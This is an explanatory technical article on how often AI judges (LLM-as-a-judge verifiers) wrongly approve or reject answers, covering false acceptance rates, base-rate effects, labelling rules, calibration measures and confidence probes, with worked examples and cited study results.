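# How often AI judges approve wrong answers: measuring, correcting and bounding the error rates of model-based verifiers

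## What a model-based judge does, and the different rates at which it can be wrong

A model-based judge, or verifier, is an AI model that receives a question and a proposed answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. Most judges are large language models, and the practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that wrote the answer is called the generator. The judge can be the same model prompted again or a different model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) compares models checking their own answers with models checking answers from closely related and unrelated models.

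Developers instruct a judge through a prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: the judge scores a single response, picks the better of two, or scores a response given a reference answer. A prompt in *V1* (2026) instructs the model to act as a contest grader and rate a solution from 1 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct), looking only at the final answer. To turn that rating into a verdict, someone must pick a cut-off, such as accepting scores of 8 and above. Many judges also report a confidence level.

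Model-based judges are popular because other ways of checking answers are limited. A simple program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but it may mark "0.5" wrong when the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Proofs and essays often have no key, and human experts are slow and expensive.

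Judges now do several jobs. They score benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes one, TCS-Bench, whose judge is given a reference proof along with each proof it grades. Judges also choose which answer a user sees, when the generator keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, the judge can supply the reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof-writing model this way. Judges also screen proofs before human mathematicians spend time on them. Depending on the job, a wrongly accepted answer inflates a benchmark score, misleads a user, or trains the generator to repeat the mistake.

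Measuring how often a judge errs requires knowing which answers are right. The verdict that researchers treat as true is called the reference label. It can come from human experts, an answer key, or a formal proof checker such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. All of these can be wrong. Lean's acceptance establishes the formal statement, as *Turing Agent* points out, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the original claim. Answer keys contain plain mistakes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

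A calibration set is a sample of answers that have both a reference label and the judge's verdict. People use it to estimate the judge's error rates, so that they can interpret the judge's verdicts on a much larger set that has no reference labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the example of 100 responses labelled by humans and 10,000 labelled only by the judge.

### Four outcomes and three rates

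Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, 600 right and 400 wrong, and approves 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Each answer is either right or wrong and either approved or rejected, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Answer is wrong | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The judge makes 110 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, so its accuracy is 89%. That number mixes two mistakes with different consequences, and it does not tell a user what an approval is worth. Three other rates do more work:

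- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts: 80 of 400, or 20%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects: 30 of 600, or 5%.
- The wrong share of approvals is the share of accepted answers that are wrong: 80 of 650, or about 12%. Statisticians also know it as the false discovery rate or the selective risk.

The false acceptance rate and the wrong share of approvals are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 80 wrong answers that the judge approved. The false acceptance rate divides this number by all wrong answers, which gives the probability that the judge will approve a wrong answer. People who design judges usually want this rate. Someone who has an approved answer needs the wrong share of approvals, which divides the 80 by all approved answers and gives the probability that an approved answer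 is wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning one kind of conditional probability into the other, connects the two. Write p for the base rate, meaning the share of right answers among all those submitted to the judge. Write a for the false acceptance rate and b for the false rejection rate. Of all submitted answers, a share (1 − p) × a are wrong and accepted, and a share p × (1 − b) are right and accepted. Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives

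wrong share of approvals = (1 − p) × a / [(1 − p) × a + p × (1 − b)].

With p = 0.6, a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.57), or about 12%, as in the table. The same relation is easier to see as a ratio:

wrong approvals : right approvals = [(1 − p) / p] × [a / (1 − b)].

The second bracket depends only on the judge's two error rates. For this judge it is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, so the judge cuts the ratio of wrong to right answers to roughly a fifth of its starting value. The final ratio still depends on the starting ratio, which the judge does not affect.

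### The same judge on harder questions

Suppose the generator now faces much harder questions and produces 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones. With the same error rates, the judge still approves 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 95 + 180 = 275 answers. Of those approvals, 180 are wrong, which is about 65%, up from one in eight before.

Accuracy does not show this. On the hard set the judge is right 81.5% of the time, while a judge that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to accuracy and proposes counting instead how many approved answers an expert must read for each right one. This count is one plus the ratio above, which gives 1.1 for the 600/400 set and 2.9 for the hard set. If only one answer in a hundred were right, the expert would read about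 22 approved answers for each right one.

The effect also appears when a model is used to detect rare violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a model labels content that breaks the site's rules. If 0.1% of the content breaks the rules and a model wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be wrong.

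A case from mathematics comes close to the hard set. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent with a built-in verifier, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. The verifier passed answers to 212 of them. Human mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong, and 137 were fundamentally flawed, so the wrong share of approvals was 68.5%. The false acceptance rate is unknown because the team did not grade the other 488 problems, but we can calculate a minimum. Counting one answer per problem and leaving out the 12 ambiguous ones, at most 137 + 488 = 625 answers were wrong, and the verifier passed 137 of them, so the rate was at least 21.9%. A verifier about as good as the one in the running example could have produced this outcome, because right answers to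 open problems are rare.

So far the false acceptance rate has stayed fixed while the base rate changed. In practice the false acceptance rate changes too, because some wrong answers are harder to catch. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave judges scientific claims to check against evidence. Some false claims had one prominent detail altered. In others the prominent detail was true, and the judge could find the error only by combining several parts of the evidence. All eight commercial models in the main comparison accepted the subtle falsehoods more often than the plain ones, on all three datasets. When Gemini 3.0 Flash checked claims about charts, its false acceptance rate was about 13% for plain falsehoods and 39% for subtle ones.

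For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems, then asked frontier models to judge them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs and rejected 3.6% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was stricter, accepting 27% of the invalid proofs and rejecting 21% of the valid ones. Both models would probably do better on an ordinary batch of proofs, because the benchmark kept proofs on which a smaller judge gave inconsistent verdicts and discarded the easy ones.

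A judge's error rate therefore depends on the answers it is shown. Even on a fixed set, the false acceptance rate is an average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts error rates averaged over many cases with a stricter guarantee that limits the chance of accepting each particular false claim. The table would show the same 20% rate whether every wrong answer had a one-in-five chance of being accepted or the judge accepted the same 80 wrong answers every time and never accepted the other 320.

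### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Most papers on judges borrow their vocabulary from medical testing, where a false positive is a healthy patient diagnosed as ill. The term's meaning depends on which class is called "positive", and authors choose differently. Some treat right answers as positive because they think of the judge as approving good answers, while others think of it as detecting faults and so treat wrong answers as positive. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), for example, counts a false positive whenever a classifier flags a valid argument. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the term in a third sense, for a correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning.

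| Work | What it calls a "false positive" | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | accepting a wrong answer | false acceptance |
| Gupta and Joshi | rewarding a wrong answer | false acceptance |
| Feng and colleagues, *Noisy but Valid* | flagging a good response | false rejection |
| Yeadon and colleagues | flagging a sound solution | false rejection |
| *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* | flagging a valid argument | false rejection |
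| *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* | a right answer from flawed reasoning | depends on what counts as wrong |

The judge in the running example has a false positive rate of 20% under the convention of Lu and colleagues and 5% under that of *Noisy but Valid*. "Sensitivity" and "specificity" also swap meanings between the two conventions. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" describe what the judge did to the answer, so their meaning is the same whichever class an author calls positive.

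### What counts as a wrong answer

All of these rates assume that every answer is either right or wrong, which causes no problems for multiple-choice questions. For proofs and long solutions, someone has to decide what counts as right, and that decision can change a judge's measured error rate even when the judge's verdicts stay the same.

A judge's false acceptance rate depends on whether a solution with a right final answer but invalid reasoning counts as wrong. Yeadon and colleagues labelled the final answer and the reasoning separately in 237 AI-written physics solutions. They found 130 that were sound throughout, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but a genuine error in the reasoning. A judge that compared final answers with the key and made no mistakes would have a false acceptance rate of zero if only the final answer mattered. If the reasoning also had to be valid,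 the same judge would have accepted 24 of 107 wrong solutions, or 22%.

Such cases are common on hard problems. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, estimate that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited to frontier models, depending on the model, came from shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. The estimate is rough because it comes from a panel of model judges that agreed with human experts about 75% of the time and caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts had marked. What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. In one example, a model has to write a 32-digit number as a product of six consecutive primes. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and finds the primes. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* counts this as a shortcut because the model skipped the derivation that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation,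 so a matching product shows that the answer is correct. Whether the solution is "wrong" depends on whether the user wants the factors or a demonstration of number theory.

Proofs with repairable gaps pose a different problem, because their quality is a matter of degree but the label is all-or-nothing. Shao and colleagues let their experts score a proof 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or omitted details. Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, has perhaps the most usable rule. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues asked referees who were unsure how serious a gap was whether they would trust a competent specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the fix.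 If so, the proof was classed as needing only minor revisions and passed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the organisers scored submissions to the project's third batch from −1 to 1 and counted 0.5 or better as correct.

No single cut-off between right and wrong answers suits every purpose. Nie and colleagues note that an error that is forgivable in a proof sketch might cause an accident in a production system. The choice of cut-off often doesn't change whether an answer counts as correct, but sometimes it does. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system whose panel of model judges passed all six of its proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The official graders gave four of the proofs full marks and the other two one point out of seven each, so two of the six approvals were wrong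 under any sensible cut-off. A later proof of the sixth problem received four points out of seven from an independent human grader, and whether that proof counts as correct depends entirely on the cut-off.

A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) discusses an invalid proof whose real error is well hidden. A judge is likely to object instead to an assumption that specialists in that area accept by convention. This still counts as a correct rejection under the definitions above, because the rates depend only on the verdict. But it happens often enough to distort comparisons. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in the test by Kong and colleagues, but the figure fell to 55.1% when the judge also had to locate and explain the error much as the experts did.

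The reasons matter because an invented objection can get a sound proof rejected just as easily. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge reported errors in 29 proofs of propositions from Euclid. Human experts confirmed errors in 26 and found the other three sound. The judge had compared those three with a fuller published proof and treated a missing case as a gap, although the propositions as stated did not require that case. Three in 29 is the share of rejections that were wrong, the counterpart of 30 out of 350 in the running example. The false rejection rate is a different figure, and calculating it would require the number of sound proofs in the whole collection.

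Finally, experts disagree about how to label solutions. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a final answer was correct, 86% on whether a solution contained an error, and only 43% on which step went wrong first. In the main study, the lead author had to settle the labels of 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that combined a right answer with bad reasoning. The labels are therefore least certain for the solutions that a careless judge is most likely to pass. Other projects handle disagreement differently. First Proof's editorial board combined two or three referee reports into a single verdict. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a count of Aletheia's research proofs that includes those accepted by a majority of assessors. The study of the Erdős problems set aside its 12 ambiguous answers.

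How researchers label disputed answers affects the false acceptance rate, so a published rate means little without the labeling rule. Suppose experts disagree about 40 of the 400 wrong answers in the running example, and the judge accepted 30 of those 40. If researchers count the disputed answers as wrong, the false acceptance rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%. If they exclude those answers, it is 50 out of 360, or about 14%.

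### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a rate measured on a sample will differ somewhat from the judge's true rate on the population it came from. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of many repeated samples, usually 95%. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, a classifier wrongly flagged 30 of 53 arguments that human annotators had confirmed as valid, a rate of 56.6% with a 95% interval from 43.4% to 69.8%.

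The width of the interval for the false acceptance rate depends on how many wrong answers the sample contains. In the running example, the judge accepted 80 of 400 wrong answers, which gives an interval of roughly 16% to 24%. If a calibration set of 1,000 answers contained only 40 wrong ones and the judge accepted 8 of them, the estimate would still be 20%, but the interval would run from about 10% to 35%. The interval accounts only for chance in which answers were sampled, not for faulty labels or for a later batch of answers that differs from the sample.

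## What a judge's confidence says about its errors

Many judges attach a confidence score to each verdict, and people who deploy them hope to use it to decide which verdicts need a second look. This works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the judge in the running example made most of its 80 false acceptances at low confidence, a user could avoid most of them by setting aside low-confidence approvals, but the scores would not help the user find them if most were made at 0.95.

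### Where the score comes from

A developer can prompt the judge to state its confidence as a number, such as "90%", next to its verdict. These numbers tend to be coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for probabilities on a task that rewarded fine distinctions. The six ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% about 91% of the time.

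Token probabilities give a finer score. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the verdict is a single token, and the model's raw scores for the two options are s(accept) and s(reject). Then

probability of "accept" = e^s(accept) / [e^s(accept) + e^s(reject)],

and the confidence is the probability of whichever verdict the judge gives. Decision models, a recent kind of judge, offer something similar. They write no text, but choose from a fixed list of labels and return a probability for each.

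A third method is to run the judge several times with some randomness and count how often its verdicts match. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran each judge ten times and took the majority verdict, so eight matching verdicts out of ten gave a confidence of 0.8. Finally, a researcher with access to the judge's internal activations can train a probe, a small statistical model that uses them to predict whether the verdict is correct.

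These methods can give different scores for the same verdict. A judge might write "95%" and still reach the opposite verdict in three runs out of ten. All four scores measure confidence in the verdict rather than in the answer, so a rejection at 0.9 implies a 10% chance that the answer is right.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if about 80% of its verdicts at confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. It is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width. They then average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, giving more weight to fuller bins:

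ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|.

Here n is the total number of verdicts, n_m is the number in bin m, acc_m is the share of those that are correct, and conf_m is their mean confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

A judge can have a low ECE even if its scores don't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. The judge in the running example is right 89% of the time. If it gave every verdict a confidence of 0.89, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would be useless for finding its 110 mistakes. Researchers measure separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores give no information, and 1 means they separate the verdicts perfectly.

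ECE also pools approvals with rejections. On the harder batch of 100 right and 900 wrong answers, the same judge is right 81.5% of the time, so a constant score of 0.815 would again give an ECE of zero. But its rejections would be right 99% of the time and its approvals only 35% of the time, so most of the answers it approved would be wrong despite their score of 0.815.

### Three measures of confident error

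Even judges that vary their scores can have the same ECE but behave very differently when their confidence is highest. Suppose two judges each give 1,000 verdicts, half at confidence 0.95 and half at 0.75.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 500 verdicts at 0.95 | 25 | 125 |
| Errors among 500 verdicts at 0.75 | 225 | 125 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
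| Error rate at 0.95 | 5% | 25% |
| Share of all errors made at 0.95 | 10% | 50% |

Suppose judge A is perfectly calibrated at 0.95 confidence but 20 points too confident at 0.75, while judge B is 20 points too confident at 0.95 and perfectly calibrated at 0.75. Averaging over the two bins gives both judges an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, but a user who acted only on the 0.95 verdicts would see five times as many errors with judge B (25% rather than 5%). *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) also objects that a small cluster of badly overconfident errors can produce the same ECE as mild miscalibration everywhere.

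The last two rows of the table are also easy to confuse. The error rate at high confidence is the fraction of confident verdicts that are wrong, so a user can use it to decide how far to trust a confident verdict. The share of errors made at high confidence is the fraction of all errors that a confidence filter would miss. This share depends heavily on how often the judge is confident. A judge that reported 0.95 confidence in every verdict would make 100% of its errors at high confidence, even if it made only five errors.

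The error rate among a judge's confident verdicts and the share of its errors that are confident can move in opposite directions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports results for JEV, a decision model, on two benchmarks where a judge picks the better of two answers. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 1.8% of the time on RewardBench and 5.7% of the time on the harder JudgeBench. But confident errors made up 19% of all its errors on RewardBench (20 of roughly 105) and 11% on JudgeBench (7 of roughly 64).

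*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, uses another denominator. Its "High-Confidence Error Rate" is the number of confident errors divided by the number of all cases, so judges A and B would score 2.5% and 12.5%.

### The confident false acceptance rate

The confident false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts with confidence at or above a stated threshold. Unlike the measures above, it separates false acceptances from false rejections. Suppose the judge in the running example gives its approvals the following scores.

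| | Accepts at 0.9 or above | Accepts below 0.9 | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 470 | 100 | 30 | 600 |
| Answer is wrong | 30 | 50 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 150 | 350 | 1,000 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the judge confidently approves 30 of the 400 wrong answers, a confident false acceptance rate of 7.5%, compared with 20% for all approvals. Wrong answers make up 30 of the 500 confident approvals, or 6%, compared with 12% of all approvals. However, the judge confidently approves only 470 of the 600 right answers, compared with 570 when all approvals count. Raising the threshold further would usually reduce approvals of both right and wrong answers. Some methods, such as the one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), use labelled data to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error limit.

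The base rate matters just as much here. On the harder batch, with the same rates, the judge would confidently approve about 78 of the 100 right answers and 67 or 68 of the 900 wrong ones. Approvals with the same scores would be 94% accurate in the easier batch and 54% accurate in this one, so no fixed conversion of scores into probabilities could be right for both. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines the related question of whether a correction fitted on one task transfers to another.

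### How overconfident judges are

Researchers have clearly documented miscalibration in judges that are now out of date. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models available in 2025 on JudgeBench, using the confidence each model stated. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 for the best-calibrated model to 0.74 for the worst. GPT-4o was right about half the time and had an ECE of 0.39.

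*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study of newer judges. It used 9,852 items from six datasets, 3,764 of which contained a hallucination of a specified type: contradicted facts, fabricated facts, claims that the supplied source did not support, internal contradictions or violated instructions. Five decision models and one text-writing model, gpt-6-sol, judged whether each item contained the specified error. The decision models returned label probabilities, while gpt-6-sol stated its probabilities in text.

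All six models were overconfident on average. Four of the five decision models had an ECE between 0.083 and 0.136, and the fifth, gpt-6-luna, had an ECE of 0.187. The ECE for gpt-6-sol was 0.157. The AUROC of the decision models' confidence ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, so it gave some, but limited, information about which verdicts were wrong.

| Judge | Verdicts at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those verdicts | Share of all its errors made there |
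|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 88% | about 85% (estimate) | 69% |
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 77% | 47% |
| clef | 25% | about 90% (estimate) | 10% |

The other three decision models, jev, d1 and pplx, made 10% to 30% of their errors at this level. The two estimates in the table come from multiplying each judge's overall error rate by its share of errors at high confidence, then dividing by its share of verdicts at high confidence. They are rough, but the same calculation for gpt-6-luna gives 78%, close to the reported 77%.

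Liu and colleagues call gpt-6-sol the most extreme case because it had the largest share of errors made with high confidence, at 69%. But its confident verdicts were probably more accurate than gpt-6-luna's, since it was more accurate overall. Its weakness is that it reports high confidence in almost all its verdicts, so keeping only the confident ones would lower its error rate from roughly 20% to just 15%. The same filter would lower clef's error rate from about 26% to 10%, but leave three-quarters of the items undecided.

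A given confidence score also meant different things on different tasks. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%. When gpt-6-luna checked responses against a source document, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. Most of those errors were false alarms, as it flagged 70% of the sound responses and missed only 2% of the hallucinations. On the same task, pplx rarely flagged a sound response but missed 31.5% of the hallucinations, so it carried the greater risk of false acceptance. Error rates for high-confidence verdicts hide this difference when they combine the two kinds of mistake.

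Difficulty probably accounts for much of the variation. In one test by Michael and colleagues, models guessed the age at which a person would die, then estimated the probability that the guess was correct to within a given number of years. Life tables supplied the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average of 81% when the true probability was 92%. Their confidence rose with the true probability, but by too little. A judge with the same pattern would be most overconfident on the hardest answers, where users most need a warning.

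Asking a second judge about the confident verdicts may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that other models repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

### When the label is wrong

Some apparent confident errors are mistakes in the reference labels. On HaluEval, a benchmark of true and hallucinated answers, *JEV-as-a-Judge* counted 171 errors in JEV's 2,491 confident judgments and 296 in GPT-6's 2,883, a higher rate for GPT-6. When people rechecked the labels of 240 answers, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors and 4 of GPT-6's 32 were still errors. The recheck covered errors at every confidence level, so it does not give a corrected rate for confident ones, but it suggests that the original comparison between the two judges is unreliable.

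A September 2026 audit ran into the same difficulty with models that were answering questions rather than judging answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six leading models answer 41 finance questions, three times each, by searching a folder that mixed relevant and irrelevant documents. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or higher.

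The program that graded the answers was too strict about form and could reject "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". Under a provisional rescoring, there were fewer wrong answers, and the share of them with confidence of 80 or higher fell to about 50%. Sánchez concludes that confident wrong answers remain common under every scoring, but that either percentage should be quoted only with the scoring that produced it. The drop makes sense because a confident, correct answer looks like a confident error when the grader wrongly rejects it, so bad labels tend to inflate the share of confident errors, which cause the most alarm.

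### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many judges now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The evidence conflicts on whether this improves their confidence scores as well as their accuracy.

The best evidence that reasoning improves calibration comes from Michael and colleagues. On the lifespan task, five models marketed as reasoning models had a mean ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But the models also differed in training and size, and the researchers told all of them to reason step by step. The comparison therefore shows that the reasoning models were better calibrated on this task, but not that reasoning for longer improves a given model's calibration.

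*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Lacombe and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), which compares vision-language models with and without step-by-step reasoning, offers an explanation for part of the disagreement. In one example, a model measures an object as 3 inches when the true length is 2. As its reasoning converges on 3, the probability of the token "3" rises sharply, because that is now the obvious way to finish the text. The probability then measures consistency with the preceding text rather than doubt about the object. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length alone does not seem to cause the rise.

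Other kinds of score did better. Agreement across ten separate runs remained reliable and often improved with reasoning, while asking the model whether its answer was correct gave mixed results. Welch and colleagues measured how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, not calibration. They cite Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence in text-only models.

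Hiremath and Hiremath report a more complicated pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model, whose calibration was worst after a little reasoning and best after a lot. This evidence is weak because the test had only 47 trick questions and the reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 and a gap of 0.245 between mean confidence and overall accuracy, but ECE can never be smaller than that gap.

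Much of the conflict comes from comparing different scores, models and tasks. For a judge that reasons first, the probability of its final "accept" token looks like the least trustworthy score. This is an inference, because Michael and Welch's experiments on reasoning tested models on their own answers, not on grading someone else's.

### Trust in one's own answers

When a generator checks its own work, its confidence has another source of bias. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open models to rate a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question. The same answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

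Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the "own" answer, depending on how the researchers elicited it. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. The researchers tried all four options in turn as the "own" answer, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. The position of the text in the conversation was enough to raise their confidence.

Presenting the answer as something the user supplied lowered the calibration error in nearly every comparison, but it did not remove the overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

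The same experiments suggest that poor calibration comes mainly from training models to follow instructions. The researchers compared each model with its base version, which had not received this training. The training raised the ECE of token probabilities by about 13 points on average, while the chat format added fewer than three.

### Reading confidence from activations

A probe estimates a judge's confidence from its internal state, without asking the judge how sure it is. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) left the judge unchanged and trained a linear model on its middle-layer activations at the last token of its output to predict whether the verdict was correct. They minimised the Brier score, the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an error.

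The probes were trained on PPE, a dataset of answer pairs. The table gives the ECE for one judge, Llama 70B, on held-out PPE questions with objectively correct answers and on two benchmarks not used to train the probe.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement over 10 runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

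The probe did much better on the first two sets and slightly worse on RewardBench, which is easier. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the RewardBench result to the probe's caution, because the judge is usually right on easy questions and its usual high confidence happens to match its accuracy there. Repeated runs did poorly, but this does not contradict the result of Welch and colleagues, because a score can rank verdicts well and still be far too high throughout.

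The probe's advantage in ranking was much smaller. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for Llama 70B was 0.581, against 0.580 for stated confidence. For another judge, Qwen 32B, it was 0.712 against 0.692. So most of the gain came from lowering the scores to realistic levels, not from identifying more of the errors. The probe is still useful to someone who needs a calibrated probability, and it takes about a tenth as much compute as ten repeated runs.

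Probes also require labelled verdicts for training and access to the judge's activations, which outside users of most commercial models don't have. If the developer retrains the judge, the probe may need retraining too.

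## Measuring false acceptance on labelled wrong answers

To measure a judge's false acceptance rate, researchers show it answers labelled as wrong and calculate the fraction it accepts. The choice of answers and the quality of the labels can change the result as much as switching to another judge would.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, followed the procedure with unusual care. They took 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions and had three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write step-by-step solutions. Discarding badly formed responses left 200 solutions. Human annotators, most of them with graduate training, then used the official solutions as a guide to mark every step as right or wrong. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier wrong step, and a single wrong step made the whole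 solution wrong. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and another hour to review.

By this standard, 42 solutions were right and 158 were wrong. Each judge then judged every step of each solution, with access to the problem but not to the labels or the official solution. GPT-5 accepted every step in 10 of the 158 wrong solutions, a false acceptance rate of 6%. It rejected at least one step in 6 of the 42 right solutions, a false rejection rate of 14%.

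The judge should have the same information in the test as it will have in use. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares how models grade the same proofs with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. It measures their agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best model scored just under 0.70 with the extra material and 0.53 without it. Someone who tests a judge with reference solutions and then uses it on open problems will probably overestimate how well it works.

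### Which wrong answers to use

Ideally, the wrong answers come from a random sample of the answers the judge will grade in use. Experts label the whole sample, and the wrong answers in it form the test. This becomes expensive when the model generating the answers is good. If it is right 95% of the time, experts must label 1,000 answers to find about 50 wrong ones. Researchers therefore often use wrong answers that are easier to obtain, such as those from weaker models or those made by planting errors in correct solutions.

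The false acceptance rate depends on the mix of errors. Suppose 300 of the 400 wrong answers in the running example contain plain errors, of which the judge accepts 10%, and the other 100 contain subtle errors, of which it accepts 50%. It then accepts 30 + 50 = 80 wrong answers, or 20%. A calibration set with 380 plain errors and 20 subtle ones would give 48 acceptances, or 12%, and one with 200 of each would give 30%. A pooled rate applies only to the original mix, but if researchers publish a rate for each type of error, users can recalculate the overall rate for their own mix.

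Errors from weaker models tend to make a judge look too good. Pandit and colleagues also tested their three generators as judges, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest generator, with 68 of its 72 solutions wrong. Those 68 make up 43% of the 158 wrong solutions, so the easiest errors weigh heavily in the pooled false acceptance rates. GPT-5 would probably have accepted more than 6% of the wrong solutions from the two stronger generators alone.

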